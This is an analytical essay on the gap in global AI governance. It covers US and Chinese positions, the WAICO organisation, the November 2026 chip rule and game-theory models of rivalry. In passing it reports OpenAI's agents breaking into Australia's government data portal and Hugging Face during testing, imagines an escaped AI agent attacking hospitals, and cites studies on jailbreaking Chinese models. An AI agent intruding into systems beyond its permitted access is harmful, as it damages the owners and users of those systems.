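Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that other governments will act if the two powers do not. They say the European Union has shifted its focus from safety towards competitiveness, under pressure from industry and out of fear of an American backlash. The British government promised AI regulation but then concentrated on attracting American investment. Many developing countries depend on American or Chinese technology and care more about getting access to it than about regulating it. International organisations generally cannot overrule their members, and Wilkinson and colleagues find that none has made substantial progress on global AI governance.

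Private ownership makes the problem harder. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, Kim (2026) contrasted AI with the early internet, which American public agencies funded and designed. Companies built frontier AI with their own money, and nearly 90 per cent of the notable models released in 2024 came from industry. Governments therefore have little influence over the technology and cannot easily see where it is heading. The gap Kim describes would exist even if the United States and China were on good terms.

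Some writers see a larger role for other countries. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that technologically capable middle powers can mediate between Washington and Beijing, and can certify AI systems when the two cannot verify each other's claims. This could help if both powers want common rules but neither trusts the other to follow them. But a broker needs access to the systems it certifies, and only the developers or their governments can grant it. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, points to many forums already aligning on how to apply AI to shared problems without demanding uniform regulation. Such cooperation may be useful, but it does not constrain companies that train frontier models.

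The claim that nobody else can bind the developers is broadly right, but it matters much more for some public goods than for others. Common rules work only if the American and Chinese developers comply, but a good team in London or Singapore could write a scientific assessment. Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey even said in October 2026 that he was more optimistic than a month earlier that countries would agree on shared standards for testing AI.

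### How strong the two powers are

Nye's version of the trap involves an established power and a rising one, so it matters how the United States and China compare. The best Chinese models have come close to the best American ones. In mid-July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. *China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE, reported that independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several composite benchmarks, which combine many test results into one score. Only OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 ranked higher.

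Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between competing answers, put Kimi K3 ahead of Fable at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that visitors see). Arena's chief executive told The Irish Times that Chinese open models had surpassed American ones. The top American systems are mostly closed, so China could lead in open models and still be behind overall.

A ranking also does not show how far third place is behind second, or how long a developer would need to catch up. *China's Next Move in AI*, a newsletter article, cautions that several of Kimi K3's published results came from Moonshot itself, sometimes with different software for different models, and that its reliability in everyday use was largely untested. Still, the gap was small enough that a speaker on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) said it had become much harder to attribute Chinese progress to distillation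 alone. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which would keep the imitator permanently behind. The speaker also credited talent and resources in China.

Comparisons of money give a much larger American lead, but they vary widely depending on what they count.

| What the figures count | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment in 2025 | about $286 billion | about $12 billion | *China's Next Move in AI* |
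| Investment in AI infrastructure in 2024 | $300 billion (large technology companies) | about a sixth as much | INSEAD Knowledge |
| Private AI investment (US) and expected AI investment in 2025 (China) | $110 billion | $98 billion | Wilkinson and colleagues |

The first row's ratio of about 24 to 1 leaves out government money, which is important in China. The two countries look almost equal in the last row because it compares American private investment with a broader forecast for China. The infrastructure figures are two years old but come closer to measuring computing capacity, and INSEAD Knowledge adds that the United States had ten times as many data centres. None of the three comparisons suggests that the United States has fallen behind.

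China is therefore a rising power in AI, but the United States is declining only in the sense that its lead in models has narrowed. It has the means to provide the goods in question, which cost far less than the sums in the table. A government that could not afford to train a frontier model could still pay scientists to write a report on one, or staff a telephone line.

Strong models do help a country lead in a different way. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) says that China's attempt to shape AI governance would gain little support if its models were not popular around the world. By this measure, China is much better placed than it was a few years ago, but it still has trouble winning trust. *China's Next Move in AI* predicts that China's control of its own internet will make some governments and companies cautious, and it calls WAICO's authority unclear. Brookings judged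 China both unable and unwilling to lead in trade and finance, but that verdict only partly fits AI. China has the expertise and money to supply an assessment, but other governments may not believe it.

### Unable or unwilling

The figures are grounds for objecting to the name "Kindleberger trap". The United States leads in AI and is able to act, so in 2026 it is more like the unwilling America of the 1930s than the exhausted Britain of that decade, although it now holds Britain's former position as the leading power.

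Others have noticed the same reversal outside AI. The economist Lubin (2026) wrote about the next financial crisis in *The 'reverse Kindleberger Trap'*. Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of his argument, under the same title, describes an established power that may have the resources but not the will, and a rising power that cannot take over because other countries make limited use of its currency. The Business Times' *From Thucydides to Trump* proposed the name "Trump Trap" for an order whose builder is still dominant but increasingly ambivalent about it.

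Supporters of the older name can reply that the trap is a shortfall in supply, whatever the cause. If an escaped AI agent attacks a country's hospitals, the harm is the same whether the government that failed to warn it was unable or unwilling to do so. Nye's later worry about American populism also allows for a leader that is able but unwilling to act.

The reply describes the harm adequately but explains it less well, because almost every global public good is in short supply. Smallpox eradication struggled to raise money even when the United States was at the height of its power. If any shortfall counts, whatever its cause, the Kindleberger trap becomes another name for the free-rider problem, and China's rise is irrelevant to it.

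Those who argue that the shift in power matters need evidence that the United States supplies less because China is catching up, and there is some. Trump has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* cites a Bloomberg columnist who thought China's progress could be a "gift" to American AI companies because it strengthened their arguments against regulation. A country with a comfortable lead might accept some burdens for everyone's benefit, then refuse them once a rival is close behind.

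Other evidence points towards domestic politics. Werbach contrasts two administrations that both saw AI as a race with China. Biden's thought the United States could lead the race but not necessarily finish it, so it made sense to work on shared dangers along the way. After an election, the outlook changed: Trump's administration thinks that somebody can win, and that winning matters most. Rivalry also does not always reduce cooperation. Washington agreed to the incident channel in September 2026, two months after Kimi K3 had narrowed the US lead. A stronger China may be a more worrying competitor, but it also has more AI incidents that Washington would want to know about.

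Since the United States is mainly unwilling to fill the gap, rather than unable, other countries can try to persuade it, offer it something in return, or wait for a government with different views. But the United States could become less able to fill the gap while they wait. Kim's argument suggests that a government that stays out of AI development loses sight of where the technology is going, so a later administration might lack the knowledge to supply an assessment or judge a warning.

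## What Washington and Beijing say they supply

Neither government accepts that it is denying the world a public good. American officials argue that global regulation of AI would do harm, so other countries lose nothing when Washington rejects it. Chinese officials present their country as a supplier of public goods. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, told an audience in Shanghai in July that China was "always committed to providing international public goods relating to AI".

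After the two governments held their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Washington research institute ICAS reported that the United States wanted AI governance to be "secure, safe, trustworthy", while China spoke of "AI for good" and wanted a larger role for the United Nations. China has kept to that position, but the United States now has a president who rejects global rules.

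### The American case

Trump's speech to the APEC leaders on 19 November 2026 was more ambivalent than his attack on "globalist regulation" suggests. In a long extract printed by The Daily Jagran (2026), he called AI "superintelligence" and described it as the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution, bringing prosperity to people all over the world. He then said "we have to watch it", and that it was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed very careful management. He rejected regulation immediately afterwards.

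The Indian news agency IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that Trump opposed "robust" regulation, while Anews and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* both give the word as "globalist". The first wording makes his objection about how strict the rules are, and the second about who writes them. Trump probably meant both, since he went on to oppose "anything to control or stifle" the technology. IANS noted that he named no rule, bill or executive action he wanted to stop. He also did not say who should watch the technology, which leaves room for national supervision and for bilateral arrangements such as the incident channel.

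The White House had set out a fuller argument in America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan promised to export American AI technology, from chips and models to applications and standards, to countries willing to join an American-led alliance. It warned that allies who could not buy American technology would turn to America's rivals. It also complained that international bodies had proposed burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for surveillance. That September, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

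Exports are meant to achieve some of what a treaty would. A foreign ministry that runs its services on American models and data centres also gets the security updates, access controls and terms of use that come with them, without inspections or parliamentary ratification. The supplier can update the safeguards when it finds a fault, which is faster than amending an international agreement.

The claim that Washington withholds nothing of value depends on how much countries lose by regulating. In the earlier example of common safety rules, each power gave up 15 for protection worth 25. Suppose the rules also slow down a very useful technology, and each power loses another 20 from the slower progress. Each would then be worse off by 10 even if both complied perfectly (25 − 35 = −10). Better verification would not help, because the rules would leave both worse off even if they trusted each other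 completely. A country that refused the rules would not be free riding, since they would produce no net benefit for it to enjoy at others' expense.

The conclusion changes if the danger is great enough to make the protection worth 50 rather than 25, because each power then gains 15 from the same rules. The American position is therefore partly a judgement about how dangerous frontier AI is, and a sound scientific assessment is as useful to a government that holds it as to its critics.

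Washington has given safety some weight. The Action Plan directed federal agencies to test frontier models for national security risks and to set up a centre where operators of American critical infrastructure could share warnings about AI threats. Both measures were domestic. Trump made a broader offer in September 2025, when he promised the UN General Assembly an AI system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. A reliable system would benefit every country, but it would not limit AI itself.

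### Does an American lead protect other countries?

An American technological lead could protect countries that have no alliance with the United States. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead and finds that its new model can break into a common type of server. If the developer tells the manufacturer, engineers have six months to distribute a fix before rival models can break in too. The fix protects hospitals in Bolivia as well as in the United States, so the lead has produced a global public good.

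This works only if the developer looks for the danger, reports it, and is far enough ahead for the repair to spread. The last condition is becoming harder to meet. Poe Zhao, an analyst quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *China’s Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026), thought the United States still had a clear lead in advanced chips, computing infrastructure and the most expensive model development, but he called China its "closest and most comprehensive competitor". Kimi K3 has since narrowed the gap. Once a Chinese company publishes a model with similar skills, American safeguards no longer limit who can use those skills.

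A country's lead in AI also does not protect anyone from accidents caused by its own systems. OpenAI's agents hacked the government data portal of Australia, an American ally and one of Washington's closest partners on technology policy. On 15 November 2026, Australia signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, the ten countries agreed on a framework for protecting sensitive technology, critical infrastructure and supply chains. This framework is a club good that does not cover most of the world.

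Some evidence supports the argument from exports. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Slovak institute CEIAS, Veronika Blablová cites studies which found that some leading Chinese models are easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable Western ones. If that difference is general, a country that chooses American systems does get safer ones.

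A country that relies on American models has to be able to get them and keep them. Blablová describes American policy on foreign access as confusing and quick to change, with brief export licences for Anthropic's models as one example, and she thinks China may look like the steadier partner. Price is another barrier. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum run from Stanford University, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China observed that the best American models cost more than developing countries can pay. American standards therefore spread least among countries with no other claim to American protection.

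Washington's best answer is that it can reduce the danger to everyone by supervising AI companies at home, because the companies that build the most capable systems are mostly American. This answer does not depend on the lead, and other countries would benefit without signing or paying for anything. America's early cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals would likewise have helped other countries even if none had joined in, though those cuts would not have been enough alone.

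The strength of this defence depends on how strict the supervision is. Blablová lists pre-release reviews of frontier models among recent American measures. Such a review can keep a dangerous product off the market, but OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, so a check at release would have come too late. Trump's promise not to allow "anything to control or stifle" AI, read literally, would also rule out some of the domestic supervision this defence relies on.

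### The Chinese case

Beijing, by contrast, sees lack of access to AI as the main danger for most countries. In its view, governance has already failed if a few rich countries keep the technology to themselves. Xi warned in Shanghai of a "new historical injustice". He also told countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a complaint that readers in Washington would connect with American limits on chip exports.

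China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, sets out this doctrine in detail. It treats the United Nations as the main channel for governance, promises developing countries help with infrastructure and skills, and encourages open-source models. It also calls for timely risk assessments, a widely recognised safety framework, and the sharing of information about threats. On paper, Chinese doctrine therefore includes all three goods that managing frontier risk requires.

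The specific offers are mostly about something else.

| Chinese offer | Who can use it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Anyone | AI systems to download and modify |
| 5,000 training and seminar places over five years | Developing countries | Skills |
| Six application centres | Members of six groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and BRICS | Help with putting AI to use |
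| MAZU, a weather-warning system that uses AI | 30 countries | Warnings of dangerous weather |
| $20 million, pledged in November 2026 | APEC economies | Cooperation and new institutions in fields such as digital technology, data flows, clean energy and small business |

Only the open-weight models pass both tests for a public good, being non-rival and non-excludable. A training place is a private benefit because only one person can take it. Weather warnings are non-rival, but China decides which 30 countries receive its MAZU warning system. The training and the warning system are still valuable as aid. Tropical storms kill people every year, and a government may save more lives with MAZU than with a report on frontier AI.

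MAZU uses AI to protect people from the weather but does not address the risks of AI itself. Trump likewise answered a question about regulation by offering prosperity. Both leaders count the benefits of AI as their contribution, but Carney was asking for protection from its dangers. IANS's list of uses for the APEC money, for example, includes nothing on testing models or responding to AI incidents, and the sum comes to about $1 million for each of APEC's 21 members.

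Many governments may still prefer what China is offering, since access matters most to countries with no frontier developer. But Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubted that China would put equality ahead of its own political preferences. She found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the language model Taiwan is building on its own government data and traditional Chinese characters, whatever Xi says about respecting other cultures.

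### The new organisation in Shanghai

Xi's main institutional offer is WAICO, the AI cooperation organisation that Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. That November, Xi told APEC leaders he hoped it would supply public goods through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards (Xi, 2025, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at Session II*). Trump had left South Korea before the session. A Reuters report published by Newsmax, *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025), contrasted the proposal with America's rejection of attempts to regulate AI through international bodies.

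WAICO has existed, at least in law, since 16 July 2026, when representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it has its seat. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European standards project.

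The founders include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Serbia. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional communications body, also lists Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July. Their signatures brought the total to at least 34. Of the two countries that lead in frontier AI, only China is a member.

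The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quotes him as calling WAICO a "natural development" of a governance initiative that Xi proposed in 2023. He added that AI governance could not be left to a handful of countries or companies. His presence gave the organisation some standing with the United Nations but did not make WAICO a UN body or widen its membership.

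Nobody outside WAICO seems to know what it spends. The foreign ministry's announcement gives no budget and doesn't say when the agreement takes effect, and Blablová wrote in August that little was known about WAICO's funding or how it would work. She thought it looked mostly like a way to group projects that China was already running with individual countries. The training places and regional centres support her reading, because Xi said China would provide them and mentioned no role for the other members.

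The mandate does not mention frontier risk but is broad enough to include it. The founding agreement refers to global governance and to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", and the RCC lists safe and trustworthy AI among the objectives. The main functions on the same list are harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. None of these involves testing frontier models, inspecting developers or warning members about incidents. Vision IAS's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) Launched* (2026), a summary from an Indian exam-coaching company and therefore a weak source, describes the focus as civilian, which would exclude military systems. The Council could probably take up frontier safety if its members wanted to, but most of them have no frontier developers to regulate.

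Experts disagree about whether this matters. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 warned in the CEIAS collection that an organisation can gain influence by training officials and setting standards, even if it never displaces existing forums. He fears that WAICO will make state control of information look normal. Schaefer was less impressed, because China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations had not been very successful. She thought this offer more attractive than most, but wanted to see a broader range of countries sign before being convinced.

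### Do access and training reduce frontier risk?

Training can help a country cope with an AI incident, because somebody has to recognise an escaped agent in a government network, disconnect the right machines and know whom to call. The Chinese offer is small, though. If China spread its 5,000 places evenly over 130 developing countries, each would send about eight people a year. Xi also did not say that the courses would teach incident response, and courses on other subjects, such as using AI in farming, would not help much with an intrusion.

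Training does even less to reduce the risk of an incident, since a well-trained official in Togo has no authority over a company in Beijing or San Francisco. Access may increase the danger. Chinese open models have passed 10 billion downloads, according to *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), a Xinhua report in The Independent (Uganda). One person can download a model many times, so the figure is not a count of users, but it suggests how widely a dangerous capability could spread.

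Open weights also have a safety benefit. Researchers in any country can examine the model without the developer's permission, so a university in Nairobi can check a claim it would otherwise have to take on trust. As open models become more capable, this benefit is less likely to outweigh the danger of releasing them. Schaefer cited the growing risk of release as one reason observers doubted that Chinese companies could keep publishing their best work.

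Her other reason was that training a frontier model is expensive, and a company that gives away the weights has trouble charging for the model. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, made the same point in the CEIAS collection. Anyone can run an open model, so competition drives the price down, and she thought Chinese developers might lack the financial strength to keep competing. Suppliers of public goods usually have trouble charging for them, and here the suppliers are private companies. The Chinese state could pay them to continue and has a motive to do so, since open models are, according to Schaefer, a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. The models would still be a public good despite the selfish motive, as the polio vaccine was, but the supply may end if the state loses that motive.

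Beijing's best answer is that access has to come before rules. Governments that have been shut out of a technology have little reason to accept limits on it, especially if the countries that shut them out wrote the limits. In 2024, ICAS made a similar proposal, that Washington and Beijing begin with AI for education and medical research in poor countries, where they had fewer security secrets to protect. Running such projects together might help the two governments trust each other over something more dangerous. The argument is plausible, but it is about how to reach an agreement on safety, and aid that never leads to one does not reduce frontier risk.

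China could reduce that risk more directly by supervising its own developers, and Xi has begun to talk as if he might. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that his Shanghai speech included his first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Euronews reported in *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) that he again called in November for the technology to remain under human control. Arcesati was unsure whether Chinese leaders meant the same thing by control as Western safety researchers do, because "controllable" can also refer to political control or a preference for domestic technology.

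Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thought the change in tone was real and linked it to China's progress. While Chinese models lagged, officials could treat the dangers of the most capable systems as somebody else's problem. For now, she wrote, China places only modest requirements on the developers of its underlying models. Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish. If that happens, countries that fear a dangerous model will gain more from it than from the training places, but China will also give away less of its best technology.

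## The case that the diagnosis is wrong

Washington and Beijing each defend their own record, but other critics reject the diagnosis itself. Some say the gap exists because the United States and China are rivals and both are too eager to lead on AI governance, in which case relations between them would have to improve. Others deny that the world needs a leading power to supply assessments, warnings and rules, which would mean that other countries could start without the two powers.

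### Two would-be leaders

In 1931, the United States did not see leadership as its job. In July 2025, by contrast, Washington and Beijing published competing plans for AI within days of each other. Emmie Hine of the Yale Digital Ethics Center compared them in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*. The American plan opens with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Hine thought the Chinese plan, with its emphasis on the United Nations, left Washington either to take part or to look obstructive.

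Two rival offers to lead AI governance can serve the world almost as badly as no offer. If each government sees the other's institution as a bid for influence, it will stay out, as the United States has stayed out of WAICO. The harm is limited for scientific assessment, because a third country can compare an American report with a Chinese one. It is much greater for safety rules, because if two rulebooks each cover half of the frontier developers, everyone is exposed to the risks from developers under the laxer rules. On this view, fear of a rising power, as in the Thucydides trap, harms AI governance more than a lack of countries willing to lead.

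Hine also doubted that the Trump administration would agree to substantive talks on global AI governance. It has since agreed to talk to Beijing, though not to negotiate global rules.

### The chip rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department released new limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced AI chips. Earlier rules had restricted sales of these chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent computing time in data centres abroad. Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected rented overseas data centres to provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

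The law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that, under the new limits, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing capacity. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Companies cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked data centres or paying a foreign company to train the model. Systems that recommend products or rank social media posts can be exempt, but systems that generate text, images or software cannot.

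Exporters also need a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the department sees a high risk of diversion to China. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

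The Vanguard USA, a minor outlet, quotes the Commerce Department's export control bureau as saying that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also leads the American side in the US–China AI dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet UDN. If both reports are right, the Treasury was discussing shared dangers with China while helping to restrict China's computing power. Bessent saw no conflict between the two, having said a few days earlier in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that the countries would keep competing but had to work together to reduce risks.

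Beijing disagreed, and its foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry said they departed from the consensus between the two presidents. It threatened countermeasures if Washington insisted on "going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute might also affect the two governments' AI safety talks.

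A week later, China passed up an easy chance to retaliate. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony, which American makers of chips and weapons need, was about to expire. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry had extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University, quoted in Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, thought Beijing was keeping the AI dispute separate from the trade truce, and said it still had a "re-escalation switch" if Washington went further.

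The episode fits the rivalry account better than the neglect account, because a government that had lost interest in the world would be unlikely to police data centres in Malaysia. But rivalry was not the only motive. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) says the Commerce Department was under pressure at home after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. It adds that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before meeting Xi, which suggests a bargaining tactic.

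The rule can also be defended on safety grounds. If Chinese developers are less careful than American ones, slowing them down gives engineers elsewhere more time to repair weaknesses. But a country cut off from American chips has more reason to build its own. Shares in Semiconductor Manufacturing International, a Chinese chipmaker, rose by as much as 9 per cent after the announcement. If China succeeds, Washington will lose the means of slowing it down.

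### When a rival's loss counts as a gain

Political scientists say a government cares about relative gains when it judges an agreement partly by how much its rival gets. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, gave a recent example, though he was not talking about AI. In The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), he denied that Washington wanted to strangle China but insisted on "a favorable balance of power" in the Indo-Pacific. The balance of power can worsen for the United States even while Americans get richer and safer.

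The earlier example of common safety rules shows how this affects cooperation. Each power gave up 15 to make its developers comply and gained 25 only if both did so. Suppose each government also subtracts a fraction *w* of its rival's result from its own. A government with a *w* of 0 does not care how its rival does, while one with a *w* of 1 minds a gain to its rival as much as an equal loss to itself. The table gives the value one government places on each outcome.

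| | Rival complies | Rival does not comply |
|---|---|---|
| **Government complies** | 10 − 10*w* | −15 |
| **Government does not comply** | 15*w* | 0 |

When both comply, the government gains 10 but subtracts its rival's gain of 10, weighted by *w*, which leaves 10 − 10*w*. If it cheats while the rival complies, it gains nothing directly, but the rival wastes 15, which the government counts as a benefit of 15*w*. Compliance is stable only if 10 − 10*w* is at least as large as 15*w*, so *w* can be at most 0.4. Complying is worth 8 and cheating 3 when *w* is 0.2, but complying is worth 5 and cheating 7.5 when *w* is 0.5.

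A government at the 0.4 limit values a loss of 10 to its rival as much as a gain of 4 for itself. Above the limit, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance is no longer enough because a government cheats even if it is certain that its rival will comply. Both governments would still prefer shared rules to none, as long as *w* is below 1, but neither can be relied on to keep them.

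Rivalry also makes cooperation harder below the limit, because a government needs more trust in the other side before it will comply. Without rivalry, a government complies if it thinks the other side is more than 60 per cent likely to comply. With rivalry, that probability must exceed 0.6 / (1 − *w*), which is 75 per cent when *w* is 0.2. When *w* is 0.4, even a government that is certain the other side will comply is indifferent between complying and not complying.

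The remedies from the earlier example still help. If inspectors can detect cheating after the honest side has spent only 5, cheating is worth 5*w* and compliance is stable up to a *w* of about 0.67. If both governments come to believe that the protection is worth 50 rather than 25, the limit rises to 0.7. Rivals can therefore agree on rules when the danger is large or cheating is easy to detect.

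Nobody can measure *w* directly. The chip rule suggests it is above zero in Washington, since the government accepted lost sales for American companies to hold China back. But the same choice could come from fear for American security. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports Bessent's view that American laboratories must keep their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. If Chinese systems are likely to attack American networks, slowing their development protects Americans whatever Washington thinks of China's prosperity.

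Rivalry also seems to vary by subject. Officers from the two countries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces, and the chip rule took effect during the talks. Neither side gains much from a collision at sea. The same may be true of an accident with an AI system, but a general limit on frontier development is different because it affects which country is ahead.

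*w* would be highest if both governments believed that the first country to build AI that matches or surpasses people across most tasks would gain lasting dominance. The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* calls this belief dangerous because neither side can be sure how close the other is, and that uncertainty might tempt one to attack the other's data centres. It also says that American policy has blocked an international safety regime and will continue to do so. That looks too strong after September 2026, when the two governments agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel even though chip controls were in force. They have not agreed on common rules for frontier developers.

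### Who gains from talk of a race

Some writers accept that talk of a race is blocking cooperation but doubt that the race is entirely real. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have used the idea since about 2018. That year, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War". His company, Scale AI, had won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022.

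The article accepts that some advocates of the idea sincerely believe it and have legitimate concerns, but says others want government contracts, looser regulation or investment returns. It says the idea may rest on misreadings of China's priorities and has crowded out other policies and weakened international cooperation. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says it is an open secret in Washington that adding the word "China" to a proposal gets it done.

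A company's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but does not make it false. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and Chinese models have since come close to the best American ones. Companies also have opposing interests. Nvidia would like to sell more chips to China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls. The Commerce Department released its November rule after he had resigned. Trump then lobbied Nvidia to bring him back.

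If companies have exaggerated the race, *w* partly reflects their persuasion, and better information could lower it. A fall from 0.5 to 0.3 would make the rules in the example stable again. But the belief can also sustain itself, because once Washington restricts chips on the belief that it is in a race, Beijing has good reason to act as if it is in one too.

### Cooperation without a leader

The other objection comes from an older debate over whether cooperation needs a dominant country. In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane argued that international economic cooperation could survive the decline of American dominance. Governments cooperate to get things they cannot get alone, but poor information and fear of being cheated often stop them.

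International institutions can reduce both problems. Regular meetings and reports show governments what the others are doing. Standing rules save them from negotiating every issue from the beginning, and a government that breaks one agreement will find it harder to get the next. Keohane accepted that a dominant country makes institutions easier to create. But maintaining an institution is easier than building a new one, so it can survive after the country that built it loses its dominance. One of his test cases was the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo.

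Much of this argument does not carry over easily to AI. The trade and monetary institutions Keohane studied already existed when American dominance began to fade, whereas most of the institutions for frontier AI still have to be built. He also mostly assumed that governments care about their own gains. Better information helps less as *w* rises, because a government that wants its rival to lose may refuse an agreement it fully understands.

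Duncan Snidal went further in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985), arguing that the decline of a dominant country can encourage cooperation. While one country provides a good, the others can safely free ride. Once it can no longer provide the good alone, they know the good will disappear unless they contribute, and a small group may take over.

In the earlier assessment example, a thorough report cost 30. Suppose each of ten middle-sized countries would get 4 from it. If all ten share the cost equally, each pays 3 and gains 1. If two drop out, the other eight pay 3.75 each and still gain 0.25. If a third leaves, the share rises to about 4.29, and the report is no longer worth paying for. One country in a group of ten may therefore try to get the report for nothing, but once only eight remain, each has a reason to stay because the other seven would not pay for the report without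 it.

In a 1991 article, Snidal also showed that concern about relative gains hinders cooperation mainly when only two states are involved. When there are more, a country that refuses a deal because one partner would benefit may fall behind all the others who accept it. AI rules are close to the two-state case, where cooperation is hardest, because there are just two leading powers. A group of middle-sized countries writing a report is much further from it.

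Singh (2026), in *Global cooperation on AI governance under way*, claims that such cooperation is already happening. His team at George Mason University uses software to find the topics in national AI strategies, which more than 70 countries have published since 2016. European Union members cluster around balancing competitiveness with social concerns, and Latin American countries cluster around building on their existing digital infrastructure. Spain appears in both groups, which he takes as a sign that ideas travel between them. Neither the United States nor China clusters with any other country.

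Singh's evidence shows that governments learn from one another, but it is weaker evidence of cooperation, which in Keohane's sense requires governments to adjust their policies to one another. Two countries may write similar strategies because they have similar problems or copied the same document. A shared approach to digital infrastructure also supplies none of the three goods at issue. Singh concedes that formal links are still hard to create, especially those involving the two big AI powers.

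### What outsiders can and cannot do

Other countries can write assessments and testing standards, but they cannot bind American or Chinese developers. The Cairo Review argues that nobody can set globally acceptable guardrails without China's government and companies, and the same is true of America's.

Outsiders do have some influence. Governments of large markets can bar unsafe products, although that would not prevent incidents during testing, like the one at Hugging Face. The Netherlands and Japan supply machines for making the advanced chips that frontier developers need, and could in principle attach safety conditions to the machines' use. So far, however, the pressure has mostly come from the United States. The Cairo Review describes both countries as unwilling participants in the American export controls of 2022.

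The November rule shows the same imbalance. Malaysia hosts data centres that Chinese companies use, but Washington claims the right to decide how much of the centres' American hardware those companies may rent. Malaysia can at least find out what is on its territory. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. Such records could help inspectors notice a very large training project, but would not show whether the developer was being careful.

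### Where the views part

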